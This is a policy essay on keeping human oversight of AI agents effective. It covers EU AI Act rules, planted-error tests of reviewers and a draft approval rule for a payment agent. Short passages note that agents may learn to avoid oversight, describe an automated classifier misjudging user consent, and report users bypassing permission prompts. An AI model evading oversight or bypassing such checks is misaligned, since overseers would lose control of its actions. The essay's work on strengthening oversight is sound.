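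A general-purpose agent could do all four jobs in the table. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify many such agents as high-risk. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that rebutting it may be difficult.

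The draft also rules out two other ways to avoid the high-risk category. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, agentic systems are assessed as a whole. Freshfields adds that only genuinely separable parts with procedural or preparatory functions can stay outside. Arthur Cox also notes that having a human involved doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. A company therefore can't avoid the oversight duty by promising that a human will be involved. In the international risk matrix for medical software, by contrast, a doctor's review can move a program down two categories.

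A firm can also make an agent high-risk by changing what it is used for. If the firm buys a general office agent that wasn't high-risk and assigns it to screen job applicants, the firm takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor normally has to help by disclosing known failures and giving access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. Without that help, the firm would have to show that people can oversee a system whose inner workings it may know very little about.

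### Whether postponing a duty weakens it

The high-risk duties were due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponement covered both the two-person rule and the graded duty, so writing a number into the law did not protect the two-person rule from delay.

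The legislators' main reason was that the supporting material wasn't ready. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, and these standards would supply much of the detail that "commensurate" leaves out. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission's guidelines on the high-risk list were due in February 2026 but appeared only as a draft in May.

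This is a practical weakness of graded duties. The two-person rule might have worked adequately from the first day without a technical standard, but companies reasonably wanted to know what "commensurate" meant before they redesigned their products.

It is debatable whether the delay weakened the law. Article 14 had not yet protected anyone, and the EU kept its wording on proportionate oversight, so arguably it only postponed a benefit. But the starting date is part of the law too, and people screened by a hiring agent in early 2027 will lack a safeguard that the original text would have given them.

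The stronger reason to call the delay erosion is the Act's grace period, which can turn 16 months into a much longer gap in protection. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The provider only needs to have sold one unit before the deadline, because later units of the same type and model share the exemption. A hiring agent launched in January 2027 would have had to comply under the old dates, but under the new ones its provider can keep selling it after December 2027 without complying, unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

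Agents change often, so many may lose the exemption quickly. But providers have a reason to argue that replacing the model inside an agent isn't a significant change. If regulators agree, agents will stay exempt even after their models are replaced.

The same law weakened another duty more clearly. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They now have to "support the development" of that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators wanted to reduce the burden on smaller companies, but the change weakened a duty already in force and affects the knowledge that human overseers need.

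Some changes tightened the rules. The law narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software used only for convenience or efficiency, but it also specified that any system whose failure would endanger health or safety counts, whatever its purpose. The EU also banned some harmful uses of image generators and gave its AI Office, the Commission body that supervises part of the Act, stronger powers to inspect and fine.

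### Training compute as a proxy for risk

For general-purpose models, the Act sets a threshold based on training computation, which has little direct connection to oversight. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must then assess and reduce those risks.

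A common approximation for the computing power needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the line. With 120 billion parameters it takes 1.08 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. The developer can work this out before training starts, whereas a company that tests for a dangerous ability has to train the model first and then interpret ambiguous results.

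Training compute becomes a less informative measure as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to train a model with a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes 10²⁵, and after that by models below the threshold. Those later models would be just as dangerous, but the presumption would no longer apply to them. Training compute also doesn't reflect the tools and accounts that people connect a model to.

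The 2026 amendment left the threshold at 10²⁵, although the Commission must update it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. In 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted the view that many models probably exceed it, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier abilities were possible with less compute. A single number can't address both problems, because excluding more of the ordinary models would mean raising the threshold and catching more of the efficient ones would mean lowering it.

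The Act partly compensates by allowing corrections in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. The threshold thus determines who has to argue first. This helps a regulator that has far fewer staff than the companies it supervises, because it doesn't first have to prove that a model above the threshold is dangerous.

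### Actions too fast to stop or impossible to reverse

Even an agent that Article 14 covers may be hard to oversee in the way the article describes. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries, a fairly stable level of risk and clear roles for the people responsible for it. Agents can plan, adapt and pass work to other systems, so all three assumptions may fail after deployment. The paper concludes that the oversight provisions are ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

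Under Article 14, overseers should be able to interrupt a system with a stop button or something similar. The simplest difficulty is that the button becomes less useful as agents get faster, even if the overseer is just as attentive. If an agent takes r actions per second and a person needs t seconds to notice a problem and respond, the agent takes about r × t actions before it stops. At ten payments per second and a response time of 15 seconds, that is 150 payments.

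The provider could build in a delay during which the overseer can still cancel a payment. Article 14 allows such built-in measures, and a court could well decide that fast agents need one. But the wording doesn't require a delay, and a provider could argue that an immediate stop is enough because it brings the system to a halt "in a safe state".

Irreversible actions cause a similar problem. Under the Act, overseers are expected to be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. They can reverse the rejection of a job application, but they can't undo an email that has disclosed the applicant's medical history. For such actions, oversight commensurate with the risk should usually mean that a person approves them beforehand. That follows from the purpose of the rule, but a regulator would have to argue it case by case.

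Singapore's official guidance for agentic AI, from IMDA, ties approval to an action's stakes and reversibility. This trigger suits agents better than the EU's list of uses because it applies to actions, so it covers a large payment by the invoice agent, which the EU's list leaves out. But the guidance is not a statute, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law, whereas the EU has the power to fine.

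*AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that an agent may learn during training to avoid oversight, or its behaviour may drift after deployment in ways that nobody can trace. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift can't currently meet the Act's requirements. If regulators agree, the graded duty would in effect forbid some agents, which is stricter than requiring a person to click "approve".

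### When the overseer takes the blame

The Act separately requires deployers to assign the oversight role created by Article 14 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Its fines target companies rather than the employee who missed a mistake. But an employer can still discipline that employee, and can use the oversight log to blame them when something goes wrong. Passi and Singh warned about this "moral crumple zone".

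Agents worsen the mismatch between blame and power because so many organisations are involved. The model's developer knows most about its failures, the agent's provider designs the overseer's screen, and the deployer sets the workload. The overseer often controls only the final approval. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen these gaps in knowledge between companies, and that duties to disclose information don't adequately solve the problem. The two-person rule puts a second person on record as having checked, but it can lead each checker to assume that the other looked properly.

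A regulator could examine the overseer's power without relying on the log. An overseer who handles 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day without breaks has 14.4 seconds for each. The regulator could also ask whether the overseer can stop the agent without a manager's permission, and what happened to people who have done so. This evidence would shift attention from the employee who approved the mistake to the company that made careful review impossible.

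### Open-textured duties and self-serving compliance

The main argument for an open-ended duty such as "commensurate" oversight is that legislators can't predict the technology. The AI Act predates the widespread use of agents, yet its definition of an AI system covers most of them because the drafters described what a system does rather than how it works. The duty also depends partly on autonomy, so a provider that makes its agent more autonomous should have to improve the oversight as well, without any amendment to the law. A rule that requires two checkers, by contrast, stays the same whether they get ten matches a day or 10,000.

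One objection to requiring "commensurate" oversight is that the company paying for oversight also makes the first assessment of how much is needed. Suppose a hiring agent rejects 10,000 applicants a month, and checking one rejection takes two minutes. Reviewing all of them takes about 333 hours, and reviewing a 5% sample takes about 17. If a reasonable person could defend either, the provider will be tempted to recommend the sample. To challenge that choice, the regulator has to show that the sample was too little oversight to count as commensurate, not just that full review would be better.

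Standards could narrow that range, but companies help write them. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that this, along with the wide discretion providers have, could weaken the limits on agents. It's too early to know whether this will happen, because most of the standards aren't finished and the duties don't apply yet. Industry engineers, however, may know best which measures work.

More detailed evidence would make self-serving assessments easier to challenge. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that companies should record a decision and a reason for every consequential action by an agent. Reading data, exporting it and deleting the original can each look harmless, but together they may be theft. Without such records, Sirkkavaara argues, outsiders have only the deployer's word that its controls work. He promotes his own open-source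 tool for keeping these records, so he has an interest in companies adopting the practice.

Another participant, Remy Wehrung, replied that the first question should be why the agent had all three permissions. He also warned that scrutinising every action could become a permanent requirement for advance permission. A regulator could use both kinds of evidence, the permissions to show that the provider accepted an unnecessary risk and the action records to check whether anybody noticed when the harm occurred.

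The 2026 amendment also created a way to turn a graded duty into a fixed one for a particular company. If the AI Office opens proceedings over a system it supervises, the company can offer commitments, and the Office can make them legally binding. For example, the hiring agent's provider might promise that a person will review every rejection. The Office would then only have to prove that the provider broke its promise, not that a 5% sample was too small. The Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially, and a much more capable model might well be such a change.

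## Keeping a requirement from weakening as agents improve

The AI Office can reopen a company's binding commitments if the facts change, and the facts about AI agents usually will. Anyone writing an oversight requirement for an agent therefore needs a way to revise it without letting it weaken unnoticed. Payment regulators have more experience with this than AI companies because they have spent years deciding which payments can skip an extra check.

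### The rise and removal of a fixed limit

A contactless card payment needs no PIN, so its limit determines when cardholders must prove who they are. According to Computer Weekly's *UK contactless card payment limits could be unlimited*, the British limit was £10 per payment in 2007. It rose from £30 to £45 in 2020, early in the pandemic, and reached £100 in 2021. The Financial Conduct Authority also limited repeated payments to a cumulative total of £300 or five payments in a row. On 19 March 2026 it scrapped both limits and let banks set their own, as Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reports.

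The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) supports the change with an industry estimate that contactless fraud costs about 1.3p per £100 spent, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud. But those losses occurred while the limits were in force and, as with the doctors' review in Utah, a good record under a check is weak evidence of what will happen once the check is removed.

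Cardholders still have some protection. Banks should monitor their fraud rates and consider letting customers choose a personal limit, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Banks also generally have to reimburse cardholders for unauthorised payments, which gives them a reason to be careful. They didn't rush to raise the limit. A firm whose agent pays a forged invoice, however, may have nobody to reimburse it.

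### Small steps past a threshold

A firm can also weaken a requirement without changing its threshold, by changing what counts towards it. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that escalates any application with at least three material exceptions, such as an expired certificate. Its software finds four in one application. One program then treats two conflicting addresses as the same building, another removes a past claim as a duplicate, and a third dismisses a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. That leaves one exception, so the application is not escalated.

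Any one of these decisions alone would have left three exceptions, enough to escalate the case. Together they left one, so no underwriter saw the application. Each program did its job properly, and an inspector who checked them separately would find nothing wrong.

The example is invented, and Kurady and colleagues don't measure how often this happens in practice, but their remedy is still useful. They propose that the final check count exceptions from the original documents instead of the tidied record. The check should accept real corrections, such as deleting a duplicate record, but re-examine judgement calls that removed an exception.

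### How each design has weakened

| Design | Amendment | Reclassification | Decay in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Anthropic ended approval by default in Claude Code in August 2026. | Claude Code exempts commands that it counts as read-only, so someone has to decide which ones qualify. | Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. |
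| One preset line | The UK contactless limit rose from £10 to £100, and then the regulator removed it. | In an example from Kurady and colleagues, three $90 purchases each pass a $100 line but together break a $250 daily limit. | DeepSeek showed that developers could reach frontier abilities with less computing power, so the EU's compute line may miss more capable models. |
| Context-indexed requirement | Auto mode's default rules once blocked uploads to a project's main branch and now allow them. | In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier saw the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. | Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat as sessions got longer, though a new model could change it. |

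Amendments have weakened all three designs, so a fixed number doesn't guarantee that a requirement will stay strong. But people can see when the number changes. Anyone could compare a £45 contactless limit with a £100 one, and the FCA received nearly 1,300 responses to an early paper on the limits. The FCA removed them anyway, as one of about 50 measures it had offered the prime minister to support economic growth.

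How easily a requirement weakens is therefore a separate question from how easily people notice the weakening. A rule that people must approve every action can appear unchanged while reviewers miss nearly everything. Under a context-indexed requirement, a firm can move a supplier from medium to low risk without changing the written policy, so there are no two versions to compare. But the automated reviewer in Anthropic's experiment held steady where people got worse, so a design whose weakening is hard to see doesn't necessarily weaken fastest.

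### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to detect decay is to plant errors and count how many get through. US airport security inserts images of fake weapons into screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process test samples without knowing the correct results. Drawing on these precedents, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Their employer, Apollo Research, has used planted failures to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they found no published test of the people who handle what the companies' monitors flag.

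Suppose the invoice firm plants 30 forged invoices in a quarter and its clerks catch 24, a catch rate of 80% with a 95% interval from roughly 61% to 92%. The clerks would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 24 or more if their true rate were at the bottom of that interval, and the same chance of catching 24 or fewer if it were at the top. Catching 96 of 120 also gives 80%, but with four times as many tests the interval is about half as wide, from roughly 72% to 87%.

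The firm should decide in advance what it will do with each result. It could treat 20 or fewer catches out of 30 as a warning. Clerks who still catch 80% would trigger this warning in about 6% of quarters, and clerks who had slipped to 60% would trigger it in about 82%. To show that a check catches more than 75%, the firm needs at least 100 catches out of 120. With 96, the bottom of the interval is only 72%. It makes sense to tighten a rule on the weaker evidence of a warning but require the stronger evidence before loosening it, since a false warning mostly means some extra work.

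The result of a test also depends on which errors it includes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were cases where information was missing from the paper. An invoice test should therefore include a missing delivery note as well as a wrong bank account. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but the firm should, by adding genuine invoices that look odd, because otherwise a clerk who refuses every invoice would score 100%.

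Clerks also need to be tested under their usual working conditions. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line of a company's financial statement, and all of them when it could look up nine. A clerk who has ten minutes for each test invoice could do very well, yet miss most forgeries on a day that allows thirty seconds each. Clerks' confidence can't replace a test, since the redesigned display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made people more confident without making them meaningfully more accurate.

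*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a study of airport tests, recommends combining results to get a large enough sample and using a large, representative set of planted items. If eight clerks share 30 planted invoices, each sees about four, far too few to rank them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that a measure can stop working once people aim for it. Both are further reasons not to use the results for discipline. They suggest responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or retraining.

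Planted tests probably make detection look better than it is because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. But planted tests also make errors less rare, which is useful because people miss more when what they're looking for is very rare.

### Refusals, exemptions and audits

Between tests, the firm can look for warning signs in its records. A single refusal rate can hide a large change, as in this example.

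| Month | Routine prompts refused | High-risk prompts refused | All prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 9 of 900 (1%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| September | 6 of 600 (1%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

The clerks may have become careless with high-risk payments, or the firm may have started labelling many harmless payments as high-risk. Planting high-risk invoices would help the firm tell which has happened. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A clerk who no longer opens a supplier's file before approving a large payment has probably stopped reviewing.

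A rise in the share of actions that skip approval may mean that actions are being reclassified. The EU's rules on strong customer authentication, published on EUR-Lex, normally require payers to pass an extra identity check but exempt some payments. Payment companies that use the exemptions must record, at least quarterly, the number of payments made under each one and their percentage of the total. If the invoice firm's unreviewed share rises from 60% to 85% while its rule and its suppliers stay the same, somebody or something is rating payments differently. The firm should track the unreviewed share of money as well as of payments.

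Finally, someone should audit the payments that the firm rated low-risk. The auditor takes a random sample and rates each payment from the original documents before seeing the existing rating, so that it doesn't influence the new one. If the auditor finds no wrong ratings in a sample of 300, up to about 1% of all the low-risk ratings could still be wrong. A person should do at least some of the audit, because similar models can miss the same mistakes.

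### Terms for changing the rule

The simplest protection is a fixed minimum, such as auto mode's rule that certain actions are never approved. *Provable Authority* (2026), a vendor's protocol for authorising transactions, describes an agent that pays a $3,800 invoice from an established supplier on its own. For a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, the protocol requires verified bank details, a manager's approval and a second approver.

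Under that protocol, approving the large payment doesn't widen what the agent may do alone next time. Salerno and colleagues similarly argue that repeated clicks on "allow" in approval prompts aren't by themselves evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision in future. If they were, a clerk who approved requests out of fatigue would loosen the firm's rule more than an attentive one.

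A floor can fail because of how the software combines rules. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, a payment goes through if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so one lenient policy can undo several strict ones. The protocol partly makes up for this by requiring a human to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions. A firm can avoid the problem by enforcing the strictest rule that applies.

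The firm should also name the evidence for loosening before anyone asks for it. EU payment law has a detailed version of this. A payment company may skip strong authentication for an online payment that it scores as low-risk, if three conditions hold:

- The amount is below a cap.
- The company finds no warning signs, such as malware or an abnormal location.
- Its fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than a reference rate.

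If the fraud rate is too high for two consecutive quarters, the company must stop using the exemption immediately. It can resume using it after one quarter with an acceptable rate, once it has sent the evidence to its regulator.

A firm with an agent could improve on the EU's rule by making the permission easier to lose than to regain. The EU withdraws it after two bad quarters and restores it after one good quarter. The firm could also judge the exempted payments separately. To get its fraud rate, the EU divides the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments, including those with strong authentication. Suppose a tenth of the money skips authentication and loses 50 cents per €100 to fraud, while the rest loses 5 cents. The overall rate is 9.5 cents per €100, which makes the exempted payments look much safer than they are.

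Loosening the rule should require approval from someone outside the team that gains from faster payments, but a manager inside the team should be free to tighten it at once. The firm can usually reverse a mistaken tightening, but it may never recover money that went to a forger. Pistillo and colleagues class weakening the oversight of AI agents as a severe or hard-to-reverse decision, and they propose that companies list the decisions of this type that only people may make.

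However, extra prompts can weaken a requirement. At the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, a clerk whose load rises from 50 prompts to 100 would catch 11% of dangerous actions instead of 17%. A change that adds prompts should therefore count as tightening the requirement only if the reviewers have time for them. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU similarly limits airport screeners to inspecting images for 20 minutes at a time, though researchers know little about how their performance changes over that period.

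Permissions should also expire. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes authority that stays available after the original conditions have changed, without anyone renewing or narrowing it. EU payment law avoids this for customers who check their bank balance online. They can usually skip strong authentication, but must repeat it after 180 days. The expiry date should be on the permission, not the safeguard, so that the firm returns to more oversight if everyone forgets about the date.

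A permission should end early if the agent gets a new model, because the evidence for granting it came from the old model. FDA's change control plans require tests of each retrained version for a similar reason. Zhu and Cai recommend writing limits on value and time, and the conditions for renewal, into the software that grants an agent its permissions. If a firm relies only on a policy document, someone has to remember when each permission expires.

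### Whether locks do more harm than good

All these conditions make any rule harder to change, including a bad one. The UK raised its contactless payment limit early in the pandemic, which a regulator couldn't have done if it first had to collect a year of evidence. A strict rule can also keep the firm from getting the evidence it needs to relax it. If a clerk approves every payment, for example, the firm doesn't learn how the agent would perform alone.

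People may also get around a rule they can't change, as many Claude Code users did by writing their own rules to skip permission prompts. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A slightly looser rule that the engineers followed would have protected Gusto better than a stricter one they bypassed.

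These are good arguments against a rule that nobody can change, but they don't support leaving each change to whoever is in charge that day. A firm can set review dates, name the evidence it will consider, and allow short emergency exceptions that end automatically. It can collect the evidence safely by recording, before the clerk decides, what the agent and the automated checks would have done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise bases any relaxation of approvals on performance data.

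Planned revision looks better than either alternative, though no study has compared the three for AI agents. But someone can amend the plan, as Anthropic repeatedly did with its safety policy. Outside approval makes this harder, but the FCA, the outside body for contactless payments, was also under pressure to support growth.

### A complete rule for the invoice agent

The firm's original rule required a person to approve payments above $500. Under that rule, twenty payments of $450 to one supplier would send out $9,000 without review. The following draft closes that gap and includes the tests and the terms for change. The dollar amounts are illustrative, and a firm would set its own from its records.

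1. This rule covers every payment the agent starts, whatever the firm calls it.
2. A person approves the first payment to any bank account and every payment above $10,000. Before a first payment, that person phones the supplier on a number from the firm's own records. Nothing below can lower this floor.
3. Unreviewed payments to one supplier may total at most $2,000 before a person reviews them together. Unreviewed payments to all suppliers may total at most $40,000 a day.
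4. A person approves any other payment that exceeds $500, doesn't match an order and a delivery note, or looks unusual to the automated reviewer. If a payment only repeats an approved one, with the same amount and account, it waits until five o'clock so that a clerk can cancel it. The rest go out at once.
5. The person approving a payment sees the original invoice and answers at most 50 prompts a day. Any further payments wait.
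6. Each quarter an internal auditor plants 30 bad invoices, adds some odd but genuine ones, and rechecks 300 random payments that nobody approved. The payment software cancels the planted payments before money moves. If clerks catch 20 or fewer, or the auditor finds a wrongly rated payment, the firm tightens the rule until it has dealt with the cause.
7. The finance manager may tighten the rule at any time, as long as the clerks can still keep to 50 prompts. To loosen it, the firm needs written agreement from its external auditor. It must also show that the checks that would remain can stop at least 100 of 120 planted bad payments of the type it wants to release.
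8. Each loosening lapses after 12 months unless the firm repeats the test. In an emergency the finance director may relax clauses 3 and 4 for 14 days.
9. If the model, its tools or the automated reviewer changes version, every loosening lapses until the new version passes the same test.

Under this draft, four of the $450 payments go out, worth $1,800. The fifth would bring the total to $2,250, so a person reviews all five. If that person wrongly approves them, another four can follow, so the rule limits the loss before the first review but not the total loss. Splitting the money between twenty new bank accounts doesn't help a forger, because clause 2 stops the first payment to each. A $900 monthly rent payment, which the old rule sent to a clerk every time, usually only has to wait until five o'clock.

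Clause 7 requires testing the checks that would remain without a clerk, because a good result with a clerk in place might be due to the clerk. The firm may also want its clerks to process invoices without the agent one day a month. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* compares such practice to pilots flying without autopilot.

Suppose the agent makes 200 payments a day, of which 40 need approval, 10 are repeats, and 150 are routine payments averaging $200. The routine payments total $30,000, which is within the daily limit, and one clerk can handle the 40 approval prompts.

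Then the number of payments rises tenfold, and 400 need approval under the ordinary terms. The $40,000 limit covers only 200 of the 1,500 routine payments, so the other 1,300 need approval too, which brings the total to 1,700. If each clerk handles 50 prompts a day, the firm would need 34 clerks. With one clerk, 1,650 payments would still be waiting at the end of the first day.

The backlog is unpleasant, but it forces the firm to decide. Without clause 5, the clerk would probably have clicked faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before anything visibly fails.

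The firm could now reasonably ask to raise the daily limit to $300,000. If the remaining checks pass the test in clause 7, they probably stop at least 75% of bad payments like the planted ones. If one routine payment in 1,000 is bad, or 1.5 a day, and each is for up to $500, the expected loss is less than $200 a day. That is far less than the wages of the 26 extra clerks the old limit would require. But under the higher limit, a trick that works every time could cost the firm $300,000 a day instead of $40,000, so the external auditor should consider the worst case as well as the average. The other 400 payments still need eight clerks, unless the firm finds a better way to pick out the risky ones.

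Next, the vendor replaces the agent's model. The daily limit drops back to $40,000 and the backlog returns until the new version has passed the 120 tests. The firm can run the tests on copies of its systems, so the delay needn't be long. The floor still applies because the payment software enforces it outside the model. In *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), a vendor's test with 14 models, no forbidden payments got past a similar check on recipients, while 140 went through without it.

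The delay gives the firm a reason to call a new model a minor update, so clause 9 depends on the version rather than on anyone's opinion of how much has changed. A vendor may change a hosted model without telling its customers, so the firm needs a contract that requires notice of changes. The auditor should write new test cases each time, since a new model may fail in ways that the old cases don't cover.

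The draft still has weaknesses. If the agent can also create purchase orders and delivery notes, it can produce the documents clause 4 compares its payments with, so the firm would have to deny it those permissions. The planted tests cover only the frauds the auditor has thought of. A clerk can also record a phone call that never happened.

Small, steady overcharging by a real supplier is harder still to stop, because the bank account is familiar, the invoice matches an order, and each amount is below $500. The firm's main chance of catching it is the quarterly sample of 300. If one in 2,000 unreviewed payments is overcharged, that sample has about an 86% chance of including none of them.
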